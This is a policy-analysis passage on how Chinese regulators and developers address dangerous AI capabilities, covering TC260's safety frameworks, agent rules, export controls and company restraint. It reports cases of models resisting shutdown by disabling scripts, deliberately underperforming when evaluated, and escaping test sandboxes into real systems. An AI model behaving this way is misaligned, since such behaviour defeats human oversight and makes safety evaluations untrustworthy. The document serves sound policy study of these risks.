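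In 2024, TC260 told providers in chapter 4 of TC260-003 to watch for deception, self-replication and help with weapons. CSET's translation uses "shall" in this passage, as it does for the document's firm requirements. But the assessment covered only chapters 5 to 8, so companies did not have to report anything on chapter 4. For each provision in chapters 5 to 8, they had to report a separate result with evidence, including for the provision on how many clicks a user needs to keep personal data out of training.

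TC260 dropped the passage from the 2025 standard when it removed the whole chapter of general provisions, which also reminded companies to follow other laws on cybersecurity and personal data. The change may have been only editorial, so it is weak evidence that the committee had decided these risks were unimportant. In practice it made little difference to the filing test, because companies had never had to prove that they followed the passage.

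The new duty to look for backdoors is the part of the 2025 standard that comes closest to addressing a model's hidden behaviour. Here too, the assessor examines the company's methods and records and does not have to search the model independently. The duty does not cover a model that has learned to deceive its developers without anyone planting a trigger.

Suppose Heron, the imaginary Beijing start-up, trains a new model that completes the simulated network attack as often as the best American models. Heron would prepare the same kinds of test questions as it did for its first chatbot, and the new model could pass with the same score. Officials would learn about its hacking ability only if they tested for it themselves or Heron told them.

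## Have Chinese regulators turned to dangerous capabilities since 2024?

Chinese regulators now write about models that deceive their testers, break out of test environments or help terrorists make weapons, but their requirements are still mostly about content. They discuss these other dangers in detail only in guidance, and the texts with legal force are vague about them.

| Date | Instrument | Status | What a developer must do about dangerous capabilities |
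|---|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | AI Safety Governance Framework 1.0 | Guidance | Nothing compulsory |
| December 2024 | Industry safety commitments | Voluntary | Keep its own promises, if it signed |
| February 2025 | National emergency plan | Addressed to government bodies | No direct duty |
| August 2025 | Ethics-review rules and list | Published as a draft | Under the draft, submit listed projects to expert review |
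| September 2025 | Framework 2.0 | Guidance | Nothing compulsory |
| January 2026 | AI clause in the amended Cybersecurity Law | Binding | No specific duty |
| May 2026 | Policy on AI agents | Official guidelines | Get better at detecting, stopping and reversing improper behaviour |
| July 2026 | Safety benchmark linked to MIIT | In development | Nothing yet |
| September 2026 | Framework 3.0 | Guidance | Nothing compulsory |
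| September 2026 | Mandatory standard for agent safety | Drafting under way | Nothing until it takes effect |
| November 2026 | NDRC announcement | Statement of plans | Nothing yet |

### Weapons and loss of control in the first two frameworks

TC260, the committee behind the filing test, released the first AI Safety Governance Framework on 9 September 2024. According to the English text in SESEC's *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024), the committee wrote it to carry out China's Global AI Governance Initiative and build consensus among governments, companies and researchers. These aims sound diplomatic, and the second version also came with an official English translation.

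Sheehan and Singer (2025) conclude in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* that TC260 probably wasn't writing its frameworks mainly for foreigners. It released version 2.0 during the CAC's annual Cybersecurity Week, a domestic event, although the United Nations General Assembly met a week later. Version 1.0 had also led to new Chinese standards within months. If Sheehan and Singer are right, the frameworks are fairly good evidence of what Chinese officials and their advisers think.

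In version 1.0, TC260 warned that AI could make it easier for people without expertise to design and produce nuclear, biological or chemical weapons. A year later it explained that developers train models on broad collections of data that may include basic knowledge of such weapons, and that some systems can also look up outside documents while they answer. People's Daily Online's *Framework seeks to keep AI in line* quotes TC260's warning that extremists could use these abilities to acquire know-how, and even to make and use the weapons. Sheehan and Singer call the passage perhaps the Chinese government's most detailed acknowledgement that training data includes knowledge with both civilian and military uses.

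TC260 proposed, among other remedies, keeping sensitive material about these weapons out of the training data. The filing standard specifies how many items companies must check for political content and what share must be clean, but it has no equivalent figures for weapons knowledge. Even if a developer removed the obvious documents, the model might still work out some of the missing steps from ordinary science textbooks, so someone would have to test the finished model.

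Both versions also dealt with AI that escapes human control. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) reports that in 2024 TC260 said it could not rule out that a future AI would obtain resources on its own, copy itself, become self-aware and compete with humans for control. In 2025 the committee added that this might follow a sudden, unexpectedly large leap in intelligence, and it made preventing loss of control one of its governing principles. Hong Yanqing, a professor at the Beijing Institute of Technology, interpreted the new principle as a guard against runaway risks to human survival.

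TC260 recommended that people make the final decision at critical stages and that developers build circuit breakers and "one-click control" for extreme situations. An off switch protects people only if they notice the problem in time and the system doesn't interfere with the switch.

Version 2.0 was also the first authoritative Chinese document to discuss the risks of publishing model weights, according to Sheehan and Singer. TC260 observed that open models would make it easier for criminals to train malicious ones, and that defects in a popular open model could spread to everything built on it. It recommended stronger assessment of how such defects spread. Sheehan and Singer find this unsatisfying, and it would not stop a criminal who had already downloaded a model. Still, most of China's leading developers publish their weights and the government has generally supported them, so TC260 was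 criticising a practice that many of its own contributors had a stake in.

### What version 3.0 adds

China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026) reports that the government released version 3.0 of its safety framework on 14 September 2026, at the opening of Cybersecurity Week in Jinan. American researchers had just issued a series of warnings about human extinction. Asked about the warnings the next day, a Foreign Ministry spokesperson pointed to the new framework and called for stronger safeguards to stop AI "getting out of control", according to ETV Bharat's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings Over Risks* (2026).

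TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) says in its preface that AI already shows signs of accelerating its own progress, with models that learn, optimise and recursively improve themselves. It calls for vigilance about whether the technology's speed and direction will exceed people's ability to foresee and control them. TC260 now treats self-improvement as a trend that has begun, whereas version 2.0 described the leap in intelligence as something that might happen one day.

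It makes a similar change in its account of misbehaving models. A box in the section on model risks describes three kinds of incident, which TC260 attributes to industry reports without naming any model. Some models kept working after being told to shut down, for instance by altering or disabling the shutdown script. Others recognised that they were being evaluated and deliberately performed worse or hid what they had done. Others, trying to raise their test scores, broke out of isolation and entered real outside systems. This last description closely fits the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents in July 2026.

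TC260 concludes that such behaviour challenges people's ability to interrupt AI systems and the validity of safety evaluations. This is awkward for the committee because its own filing test depends on a model answering an assessor as it would answer anyone else. A model that behaved well only when it recognised a test could pass with a high score.

A Chinese model has shown the same problem as American ones. The Straits Times reports that Moonshot's Kimi K3 got around the limits of a UK AISI testing environment in August. On 1 September Wang Lihong, a senior CAC official, called for particular vigilance against frontier models that bypass their sandboxes and attack external production systems, according to The Standard's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026).

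Version 3.0 also has a section on cyberattacks. TC260 expects AI to let people with little skill carry out complex attacks by giving instructions in ordinary language, and expects defences based on fixed rules to fail. It adds that an agent pursuing a legitimate goal might begin an attack on its own. The filing standard's 31 risks do not include this.

TC260 now accepts that users can remove, weaken or bypass an open model's safeguards and that nobody can update every copy of the model. It also criticises closed models, because their makers design the safeguards alone and outsiders find them hard to audit.

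According to *중국의 섬뜩한 AI 위험 경고, 우리는 무엇을...*, an article on the South Korean news site OhmyNews (2026), the framework covers all the catastrophic risks that worry American legislators. But it also covers illegal information that threatens the state's ideology, "cognitive warfare", and feeds that show people only what they already like. TC260 has added loss of control to the Party's older concerns without removing any that mattered to the censors.

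### Innovation comes first

In its opening principles, TC260 calls for active research into shared norms for dealing with catastrophic AI risk. This wording is notable in an official Chinese text, but it does not yet commit anyone to anything, because the norms do not exist and TC260 proposes only to study them.

The same sentence makes promoting innovation the "first priority", a phrase the Party has used about economic development since the early 2000s, and then describes preventing and defusing risk as the framework's starting point and ultimate purpose. It can be read as favoring either caution or ambition. The first detailed principle resolves some of this ambiguity. Under the principle, regulators should be tolerant of research and applications and use sandboxes, which are supervised trials with relaxed rules, to give companies room to make mistakes. They should also act promptly on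 risks to national security and human survival.

TC260 also lists foreign export controls as a safety risk. In its section on computing infrastructure, it complains that certain countries use technological monopolies and export restrictions to cut the global AI supply chain, which could leave others without chips, software and services. Many people who fear loss of control welcome a chip shortage because it slows the training of more powerful models, but TC260 classifies it as a danger. A policy that gave Chinese laboratories more computing power could therefore count as a safety measure, even if they used it to train a more dangerous model.

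Some of the official concern about dangerous capabilities is about American models. Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, wrote on 13 September that Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber could seriously threaten China's critical infrastructure. He may well be right, but a government that sees the danger mainly in a rival's models has much more reason to improve its defences and build equally capable models than to restrain its own developers.

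### A grading system with five levels

SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* lists principles for grading risk among the main additions of 2025. Under these principles, regulators should match their demands to the severity of the risk. TC260 grades risk by the setting in which people use a system, how intelligent the system is, and the scale of its use, and version 3.0 keeps these three factors. OhmyNews reports that version 3.0 grades risks on five levels and leaves detailed rules to each industry.

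Grading systems partly by intelligence comes closer to addressing dangerous capabilities than the filing rules do, since those depend on a service's influence over public opinion. The other two factors, scale and setting, depend on how people use the system. Suppose Heron, the imaginary Beijing start-up, trains a model that can break into well-defended networks, and only its own 40 engineers use it. The model would score high on intelligence but low on scale and perhaps on setting. A mediocre diagnostic tool used in a thousand hospitals might receive a higher grade. That makes sense for ordinary accidents, but Heron could lose control of its model even if nobody outside the company used it.

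The framework is guidance, so putting a model in the highest grade would not by itself stop Heron from releasing it. The grades would have legal effect only if a standard or a regulator attached duties to them. TC260 began to move in that direction ten days after it released version 2.0, when it invited organisations to help draft a formal standard on classifying and grading risk, according to Sheehan and Singer.

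### New duties for AI agents

In May 2026 the CAC, the NDRC and MIIT issued a joint policy on AI agents. It is the clearest case of Chinese regulators telling developers to address AI that acts against people's intentions. The policy lists "operational loss of control" among the security risks of agents, along with data poisoning, manipulation of algorithms and system vulnerabilities.

According to The Standard, developers must become better at detecting, intervening in, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour by their agents. They should also tell users about decisions an agent makes on its own and leave the final decision to the user.

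If Heron sells an agent that manages other companies' servers, it should be able to notice when the agent starts deleting the wrong database, stop it and restore the data. Heron could do much of this with activity logs, limited permissions, backups and an off switch. These are useful, but Heron could provide them without finding out whether its agent can break into a stranger's server or would disable the logs to finish a task.

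The word "operational" seems to refer to failures like the deleted database, not to an AI that copies itself and competes with humans for power. Measures against the first kind of failure may still help with the second, since engineers who can't stop an error-prone agent have little chance of stopping a more capable one. But those measures assume that the agent isn't trying to get around them.

It is unclear how binding the policy is. The Straits Times calls it guidelines, while The Standard, which carries another version of the same Reuters story, calls it both a policy and rules. Neither article mentions a penalty, a numerical threshold or a test that an agent must pass before release. An instruction to "improve your ability to intervene" is also difficult to enforce against a company that has made only a small improvement.

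A mandatory national standard for agent safety could impose the binding requirements that the policy lacks. Brian Tse, the head of Concordia AI, told Reuters that it would be the first of its kind in the world. By mid-September 2026 China had begun drafting the standard, but companies do not have to comply with a draft.

An appendix on managing agents in version 3.0 gives some idea of what the drafters might include. According to OhmyNews, it advises developers to give each agent a unique identity and only the permissions it needs, have a person approve risky operations, and cancel the agent's credentials when it is no longer used. China has already published a standard on agents' identities, GB/Z 185-2026, but the prefix GB/Z marks it as guidance that companies need not follow.

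If the mandatory standard follows this approach, it will regulate what an agent has permission to do. People worried about dangerous capabilities would also want it to cover what the underlying model can do when somebody ignores or removes those permissions.

### Laws, plans and a benchmark

The amended Cybersecurity Law, in force since 1 January 2026, contains China's highest-ranking legal provision on AI safety. The provision commits the state to supporting AI research and computing infrastructure, and to improving ethical norms, monitoring risks and strengthening safety supervision. It gives regulators a firmer basis for future rules but sets no specific requirements for developers.

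The national emergency plan of February 2025 includes AI safety in the government's preparations for major incidents. This should improve the state's capacity to act, because officials who have planned for an AI emergency should react faster to one. However, the plan covers how the authorities respond to an incident, not whether a company should have built the system involved.

The draft ethics rules that MIIT and other agencies published in August 2025 would have applied to research as well as finished products, whereas the Generative AI Measures exempt research. The draft listed projects that would need an additional review by experts, including highly autonomous decision systems for settings that involve risks to safety or health. Alongside this newer criterion, the list kept the older political one, with an entry for models able to mobilise public opinion.

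In July 2026 a research centre under MIIT began recruiting companies and experts to build a safety benchmark, a standard set of tests for comparing models. *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Chen, 2026) lists its six dimensions as content safety, value alignment, robustness, fairness, privacy and trustworthiness. The benchmark will cover 31 risks in five categories, the same numbers as in the filing standard, so the centre has very likely adopted TC260's list. It will at least include automated stress tests and jailbreaks, while the filing test uses prepared questions that may not include either. None of the six dimensions obviously covers biological weapons or autonomous hacking.

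China also lacks a public body clearly responsible for testing frontier models. It launched the China AI Safety and Development Association in February 2025 as its counterpart to the British and American AI safety institutes. Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025), in *How Some of China’s Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*, found that the association was a coalition of existing institutions whose main function was to represent China abroad and advise the government. In June 2025 it did not appear to be set up to test frontier models itself. Chinese standards do allow developers to hire outside assessors, and officials see a role for independent researchers in auditing open models.

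### What the companies have promised

In December 2024, seventeen Chinese companies made voluntary commitments that included testing their models for safety risks, being more transparent and supporting research on frontier safety. Each company could decide for itself how bad a test result had to be before it delayed a release.

DeepSeek published a more specific policy two years later. It has three levels, which depend on how a new model compares with existing ones, according to IT之家's *DeepSeek 发布开源 AI 风险管控文件*.

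| Level | How capable the model is | Conditions for release |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | DeepSeek may offer the service and publish the weights |
| L2 | At least equal to the strongest open-weight model, but below the global frontier | Analysis of red lines, strict mitigation and explicit approval; before publishing weights, also tests with the safeguards off |
| L3 | At or above the global frontier | Analysis of red lines; no open weights unless DeepSeek can show a sufficient safety margin |

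The government's texts lack this kind of stop condition. At L3, DeepSeek has to keep the weights private unless it justifies an exception. Testing without safeguards at L2 is also right for an open model, since users can remove them.

However, the levels measure a model against its competitors rather than against a fixed amount of danger. If another company published a model that could design a pathogen, DeepSeek's next model could have nearly the same ability and still count as L1. The rule has some logic, because a slightly weaker model adds little to what criminals can already download. But if every developer used it, the permitted amount of danger would rise each time one of them exceeded it.

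DeepSeek also enforces the policy itself. A regulator could make such levels binding, but it would then need its own way to determine a model's level.

### Does guidance become duty?

Sheehan and Singer argue that China is likely to turn its frameworks into binding standards and regulation much faster than the United States does with similar guidance. They compare version 2.0 with NIST's AI risk management framework, which is also non-binding. Four months after releasing version 1.0, TC260 published a draft map of the standards needed to implement it. The standards on labelling AI-generated content took effect in September 2025, almost exactly a year after version 1.0.

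The labelling case shows how quickly the Chinese system can work, but it doesn't show that the framework caused the labelling duty. Regulators were tightening an existing rule, since the Deep Synthesis Provisions had required some labels from January 2023, twenty months before version 1.0 of the framework.

AI companions are a better example. In September 2025, TC260 warned in version 2.0 of its framework about people becoming emotionally dependent on AI that imitates a human being. Binding rules on such services took effect in July 2026, and Doubao and Qwen switched off features that users liked. The warning may not have caused the rules either, since the CAC guided the framework and also led on the regulation, and could have had both in mind. Even so, it would have been a mistake to dismiss the warning as mere vocabulary.

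In the 2025 version of its test standard, however, TC260 dropped the 2024 passage on deception, self-replication and weapons but kept the numerical tests for content. Regulators use that standard for approvals, while TC260 now covers dangerous capabilities in frameworks that companies can ignore.

The rules on labels and companion apps may have become binding first because officials and ordinary users can check both by looking, while nobody can check a model's hacking ability that way. Sheehan and Singer think China's system for evaluating frontier risks lags behind America's, though they believe the Party is investing in it.

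For these reasons, the first binding rules on loss of control will probably cover agents in use, where regulators can ask for logs, permissions and off switches. If they move at the pace of the labelling and companion rules, some could arrive in 2027. A requirement to measure a model's dangerous abilities and hold the model back if those abilities exceed some level looks considerably further away.

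The NDRC's announcement of 3 November 2026 fits that forecast. National Business Daily (2026) reports in *如何应对人工智能就业替代风险？* that Wang Ruomeng, a deputy director in the NDRC's high-technology department, said China would speed up work on a comprehensive AI law and establish safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI. Such standards could matter a great deal because they would cover the development stage, which the Generative AI Measures leave out. Wang also said the government would push developers to disclose safety risks promptly and to report incidents and vulnerabilities on their own initiative. Such a duty might have covered an unreleased model that deceived its engineers, which the present reporting rules could miss.

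But Wang gave no date, and spoke of encouraging companies to do these things. He also promised transition periods, lower compliance costs, more sandboxes and more tolerance for error. Another official at the same press conference expected the output of China's emerging pillar industries to double to more than 10 trillion yuan by the end of the current five-year plan. Economic planners naturally talk about growth, but this planner has also co-signed the main rules on AI.

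Wang also linked safety to the year's incidents. He said that a Chinese model had recently helped respond to an international emergency, according to Sina Finance's *国家发改委：人工智能安全挑战需要各国共同面对*. He probably meant Hugging Face's use of the Chinese model GLM-5.2 to investigate the July break-in. He proposed that countries cooperate on safety standards and warn each other about vulnerabilities. The commerce ministry used similar language about keeping AI "under human control" when it proposed export controls on advanced models, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech*.

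The political signals have become stronger too. Xi Jinping said in July that AI should always remain under human control. On 16 November, an article in the Party's main theoretical journal, *Qiushi*, warned that in an "intelligence explosion" AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival. In *Trump on superintelligence*, jacquesthibs (2026) relays Sheehan's judgement that this was the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet. He adds that some may read the article as the journal's own view rather than a change of policy, and that it did not call for a slowdown.

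Officials who look to such articles for guidance can now work on the subject, which they may not have felt free to do in 2023. The agent standard will be an early sign of what they will do. Chinese regulators will have set their first real limit on a dangerous capability if the final text requires developers to test whether an agent can escape its sandbox and bans the release of any agent that can. Requiring only logs, permissions and an off switch would make agents easier to supervise but leave companies to decide what to build.

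## Do the export controls proposed in 2026 restrain capabilities or protect an asset?

An export ban may become China's first legal limit on a dangerous AI capability. On 16 October 2026 the commerce ministry (MOFCOM) and the Ministry of Science and Technology proposed banning companies from exporting AI that is very good at attacking computer systems, escaping from test environments or copying itself. The same draft would require export licences for China's largest and highest-ranked models, apparently because they are valuable. Neither rule would stop a Chinese company from building these models or using them in China.

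### What Announcement 48 proposes

The draft, Announcement 48, would add 40 entries to China's export-control catalogue. Of these, 23 concern AI, 12 solar power and five biomedicine. The catalogue bans some exports and requires licences for others. *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026), a note by the Beijing law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal, counts six bans and 17 licence requirements among the AI entries.

Comments closed on 15 November 2026. On 20 November, Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026) described the entries as proposals whose scope was unsettled. Geopolitechs' *MOFCOM Tightens Export Controls on Gallium Extraction and Battery Cathode Material Technologies* reports that the ministry opened consultation on the previous revision on 2 January 2025. The ministry adopted that revision in July 2025. At the same pace, the AI entries would take effect in the spring of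 2027.

The ministry sometimes moves faster. *China to impose export controls on certain legged robots, related software, technologies* (Global Times, 2026) reports that the ministry announced final controls on walking robots on 30 November, which take effect on 29 December. Those controls belong to a separate system for goods with military uses.

One duty in Announcement 48 already applies. Since 16 October, companies have had to register with the ministry before they export any of the 40 technologies, even if the export was already under way. They must register when they sell the technology to a foreign owner, license it for use abroad, or let a foreigner take ownership or control of it. A deal like Meta's purchase of Manus could fall under the last of these. ChinaTalk found no such registration scheme in earlier revisions, and thinks Beijing is gathering data before it decides what to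 license.

### Which models would need a licence?

A company would need a licence to export the core technology of any model that was trained with at least 10²⁶ FLOP of compute (the threshold in California's SB 53), has at least 2 trillion parameters, or ranks among the world's top ten on certain measures at the time of export. Core technology includes the weights, important intermediate versions, the source code, the architecture, and methods for training or running the model more efficiently.

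When the ministry published the draft, no Chinese model was known to meet the compute test. ChinaTalk cites estimates from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI models, that the largest Chinese training run used about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, a fifth of the threshold. But four models met the size test: Kimi K3, Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 and two versions of Alibaba's Qwen3.8.

The two tests give different results because many large Chinese models are "mixtures of experts", which use only a small part of the network at a time. A common approximation for training compute is

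*C* ≈ 6*ND*

where *N* is the number of parameters the model uses for each token (a word or part of a word) and *D* is the number of tokens in its training. Alibaba released Qwen4-Max in November. TecAdmin's *Qwen4-Max Released* (2026) reports that it has 2.4 trillion parameters but uses only 71 billion for any one token. By this formula, it would reach 10²⁶ FLOP only after training on about 235 trillion tokens. A model that used all 2.4 trillion parameters for every token would get there with about 7 trillion.

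The size test therefore suits Chinese models better, but companies can avoid it more easily. A developer could design a model with 1.9 trillion parameters and train it for longer. Alibaba seems to be pursuing larger models instead, since it announced plans in September for models with 5 to 10 trillion parameters.

The ranking test is the vaguest. It can use Chinese or foreign rankings of overall performance, particular skills, worldwide use, safety or training efficiency, and the draft does not specify whose rankings count. ChinaTalk points out that a top-ten place on one narrow measure might be enough to meet the test. The table applies the tests to four models.

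| Model | Total parameters | Position under the draft |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | Passes the size test, but exempt because Moonshot has published the weights |
| Qwen4-Max | 2.4 trillion | Passes the size test; Alibaba also claims sixth place on a coding leaderboard |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | Under 2 trillion | Fails the size test, but in October it was the most-used model on the platform OpenRouter |
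| Tencent Hy4 preview | 770 billion | Fails the size test, and exempt because Tencent published it in August |

Some entries depend on the training data instead. Companies could not export models trained on "core data", meaning data whose leak could seriously threaten political security, the economy or social order. Models trained on the less sensitive "important data" would need a licence, unless that data was legally public or made up no more than 0.1 per cent of the total and met further conditions. These entries protect state information, and they could cover a model that couldn't hurt anyone.

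### The ban on offensive cyber abilities

The proposed cyber ban is based on what a model can do. It covers AI that generates malicious code and changes it to avoid detection, if the technology exceeds certain thresholds and could be used to attack critical infrastructure, defence or core government systems. Alex Colville, an analyst at the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, reports that the criteria include high success rates at running malicious code, evading defences, escaping sandboxes and self-replicating.

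Suppose Heron, the imaginary Beijing start-up, trains a model that exceeds the thresholds and wants to publish its weights. The ministry treats publication as a form of export. It offers quick approval for publishing technology that needs a licence, but not for publishing banned technology. Heron would apparently have to keep its weights private because its model was too good at hacking. The CAC's filing rules would not have required that.

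Heron might not discover that it had a problem, though. Under the current registration rules, exporters decide for themselves whether their technology is on the list. If the final catalogue works the same way, Heron will assess its own model's hacking ability, much as it now writes its own questions for the filing test.

Heron could also classify its model under a less sensitive category. The draft would require a licence for AI that helps find software vulnerabilities, rather than ban it, because defenders need such tools to repair their systems. But attackers also start by finding vulnerabilities, and a general-purpose model that is good at finding them will often be good at exploiting them. The boundary between the ban and the licence will depend heavily on how the ministry measures each ability.

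The draft exempts AI technology that is already public, so it does not cover some models that have begun to show these abilities. Science and Technology Daily describes an Anthropic study in which the open Chinese model GLM-5.2 spread across a simulated network of devices in most trials. The exemption also gives developers a reason to publish powerful models before the catalogue takes effect. ChinaTalk expects this incentive to matter for models near the size threshold.

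The proposed controls also leave a gap on biological weapons. Among the biomedical entries, the ministry proposes to ban exports of techniques for genetically modifying pathogens to give them new functions. But none of the AI entries that Akin lists applies to a model based on whether it could teach somebody those techniques.

### What companies could still do

The draft regulates the export of technology from China. A company could train a model above all three thresholds, give it strong hacking abilities and use it in China without needing permission under these rules. For a model that needs a licence, how the company takes it abroad matters as much as the model itself.

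| What the company does | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| Builds or uses the model inside China | Outside the controls |
| Serves foreign customers through an API, app or website | Outside the controls |
| Provides a lightweight version that runs on a customer's device | Outside the controls |
| Runs the model on its own cloud servers abroad | Export, with an automatic licence available |
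| Publishes the weights | Export, with an automatic licence available |
| Installs the model on another company's servers abroad | Export, with an ordinary licence required |

The exemption for online access is reasonable if the aim is to prevent misuse, because a provider that runs the model itself can watch for attacks and cut off a customer. But the ministry gave this exemption only for models in the licensed category, so it is unclear whether Heron could offer foreigners online access to a model that fell under the cyber ban.

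The proposed rules on publishing model weights are much harder to justify as a safety measure. Heron would need an ordinary licence to install its model on one foreign bank's servers, but could get an automatic licence to give the weights to everybody. In its questions and answers, which IT之家 reprinted, the ministry promises that companies will be able to export almost as soon as they report (*即报即出*). It offers the same treatment for joint research abroad and work on international standards.

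Nobody outside the ministry knows how automatic these licences will be. Colville notes that China has no established procedure for issuing them for technology exports, while automatic import licences for goods usually take ten working days. He expects officials mostly to monitor open-source releases, because the leadership's AI strategy depends on them. But he warns that the ministry will gain the power to delay or block releases, and notes that it disrupted the global supply of rare earths in 2025 by processing ordinary licences slowly.

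Even for a small release, it can be hard to tell whether the draft applies. Four days after the announcement, DeepSeek published DeepInfer, a program that makes AI models cheaper to run. DeepInfer contains no model, but the draft covers methods for running leading models efficiently, and DeepInfer supports the model that topped OpenRouter's usage list. A company in DeepSeek's position would have to guess whether the ministry would use that list to decide which models are leading.

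### Safety or industrial protection?

The ministry gives safety as its reason for the AI entries. It warns that terrorists or other malicious groups could use the banned cyber technology against critical infrastructure, and says the controls will help keep AI under human control. It also calls the revision routine and denies that it targets any country.

Chinese commentary gives more weight to protecting technology. Analysts quoted in Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) said that China used to rely on imported technology but now exports its own, so it has to update the catalogue to protect national security and keep core technologies from leaving the country. Ryan Etzcorn of the consultancy Ankura China Advisors called the update "more than routine maintenance" in the Bloomberg report that The Straits Times carried. He thinks Beijing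 is protecting industries where its lead is growing.

The catalogue's history supports Etzcorn's view. In 2020 Beijing added algorithms to the catalogue after the Trump administration threatened to ban TikTok unless its owner sold the American business. In a note to its translation, *Chinese Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export* (2025), CSET interprets the addition of battery technologies in 2025 as a sign that China is confident it leads the world in them.

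Several details of the new draft also make little sense as safety measures. A model could need a licence because it ranks among the ten safest in the world. The draft would ban exports of some very accurate systems for detecting deepfakes, although foreigners could use them to protect themselves. And the ministry promises to remove technologies from the catalogue once they are no longer advanced. An old model can still help a criminal hack into a hospital's computers, although it adds less danger once better ones are freely available.

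Industrial protection does not fully explain the controls either. If Beijing mainly wanted to keep its best technology secret, it would hardly offer automatic licences to companies that give their weights away. That concession fits a third aim, getting the rest of the world to use Chinese models. The ability to escape from sandboxes is also not an obvious commercial asset. The ministry probably included it because officials had seen what models with this ability did in the summer of 2026.

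According to ChinaTalk, the entries on frontier models, chip design and computing clusters mainly protect intellectual property, while those on cyber abilities and training data mainly protect state security. It adds that Xi Jinping does not separate the two purposes, since he said in 2020 that protecting intellectual property bears on national security. Officials may therefore not think they are choosing between the two purposes.

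This is a reasonable way to divide the draft, though "state security" is narrower than what people worried about AI risk have in mind. A government might ban exports of hacking tools because it wants to keep them for itself. Charles Li, chief analyst at the cybersecurity firm TeamT5, told Bloomberg that Beijing increasingly sees its models' cyber abilities as "strategic assets". Whatever the government's motive, the ban would reduce the number of people abroad who could attack a power station with Chinese AI, but it would do almost nothing about the risk of losing control of AI inside China.

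Beijing's conduct in trade talks may eventually provide better evidence of its motives. It already suspends some export controls when relations with Washington improve. Global Times' *China to continue suspending export controls of dual-use items* (2026) reports that the ministry extended a pause on controls over gallium, germanium and other materials bound for the United States until 27 January 2027. If Beijing offered to drop the AI licences in exchange for American chips, that would suggest it had seen them as a bargaining tool. If it refused to relax the cyber ban whatever Washington offered, that would support the safety explanation.

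### Why did Chinese developers weaken their models?

Chinese developers have begun to restrain some models even though the catalogue has not changed. In November, Luz Ding and Mark Anderson reported for Bloomberg that Alibaba, Tencent and Moonshot had released models with weaker offensive cyber abilities and stronger defensive ones. Tencent reduced the offensive abilities of Hy4 before releasing it early that month, and Moonshot did something similar with Kimi K3.1 Pro. Alibaba launched Qwen4-Max on 16 November without publishing its weights.

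The companies weakened models because of what the models could do, which is restraint in the strict sense. Ding and Anderson say this followed the proposed export ban, but they don't quote any company that gives the ban as its reason, or report test scores that would show how much ability the models lost.

The companies' own explanations are brief. Yao Shunyu, Tencent's chief AI scientist, said at an event in Hong Kong that models' cyber abilities, and soon their biological ones, would reach a point "where it's actually possible to do harm". That is a safety reason that doesn't depend on export law. In the part of its press release that TecAdmin quotes, Alibaba promised to publish smaller Qwen4 models soon but didn't explain why it was withholding the largest.

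Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that on 14 August, two months before the ministry's proposal, Z.ai delayed publishing the weights of GLM-5.3 by two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws. Z.ai used the time to test the model and strengthen its safeguards, and it warned organisations about vulnerabilities in their systems before publishing the weights. So at least one leading Chinese developer took cyber risk seriously without an export ban, though the delay was short.

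The dates of the November releases are weak evidence of whether the proposal influenced Tencent. If Tencent excluded hacking material from Hy4's original training data, it probably had to decide on that before 16 October, but it could have added filters or retrained a finished model within weeks. The ministry says it consulted major companies before publishing the draft, so Tencent may have known what was coming and acted on it before October. If Tencent acted later, it could still have done so for other reasons.

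Foreign incidents gave the companies another reason to act, because a company that hopes to sell AI to foreign banks has to worry about its reputation whatever the ministry decides. Kimi K3 had broken out of a British test environment in August, and in October researchers at the security company CrowdStrike said hackers had used a DeepSeek model against organisations in 14 countries. American developers had been limiting access to their own most capable hacking models for months. The Straits Times' *Alibaba unveils new flagship AI model in riposte to US rivals* links the upgraded security measures in Qwen4-Max to such incidents and compares them with the steps taken by Tencent and Moonshot.

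The proposal still seems likely to have contributed to the cyber reductions. The ban would depend on a model's measured abilities, so a developer that keeps those abilities below the thresholds can keep publishing and exporting its models. This incentive applies even to models below the size test. The preview of Hy4 that Tencent published in August had 770 billion parameters, far below that test, so if the final version is similar in size, the size test cannot explain why Tencent weakened its cyber abilities. Most plausibly, incidents had already worried the companies and the proposal gave them another reason to act.

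The proposal is a much weaker explanation for Alibaba's decision to withhold the weights of Qwen4-Max. At 2.4 trillion parameters, the model would need a licence under the draft, but publishing the weights would qualify for an automatic one. Alibaba could have avoided even that by publishing before the catalogue took effect, so the licensing rules alone would have been a reason to publish sooner.

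Alibaba had a clear commercial reason to wait. Once weights are public, other cloud companies can often run the model and compete with its developer on price. If the weights stay private, customers who want Alibaba's best model have to use its own service, which charges $1.50 for a million input tokens and $4.50 for a million output tokens. *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights* (Stan, 2026) contrasts the decision with Alibaba's treatment of earlier Qwen flagships, but the company had also withheld the weights of Qwen3-Max, its largest model of 2025. Selling the best model and giving away smaller ones is an ordinary business strategy, and Alibaba would have had reason to follow it even without any fear of hackers.

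Safety may also have been a reason, and the smaller Qwen4 models will provide some evidence. If Alibaba publishes them with their hacking abilities intact, it probably kept the large model closed mainly to sell access to it.

The reductions also have limited effect. Xiaojian Li, the founder of the AI safety firm Fangcun AI, told Bloomberg that removing material on cyberattacks from a model's training makes misuse harder but cannot eliminate the risk. Someone with the weights of Hy4 or Kimi K3.1 Pro could try to train the missing skills back in. If Tencent weakened Hy4 only after training it, it once had a more capable version, which the draft would let it keep and use inside China.

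## Has Beijing accepted slower AI progress as the price of control?

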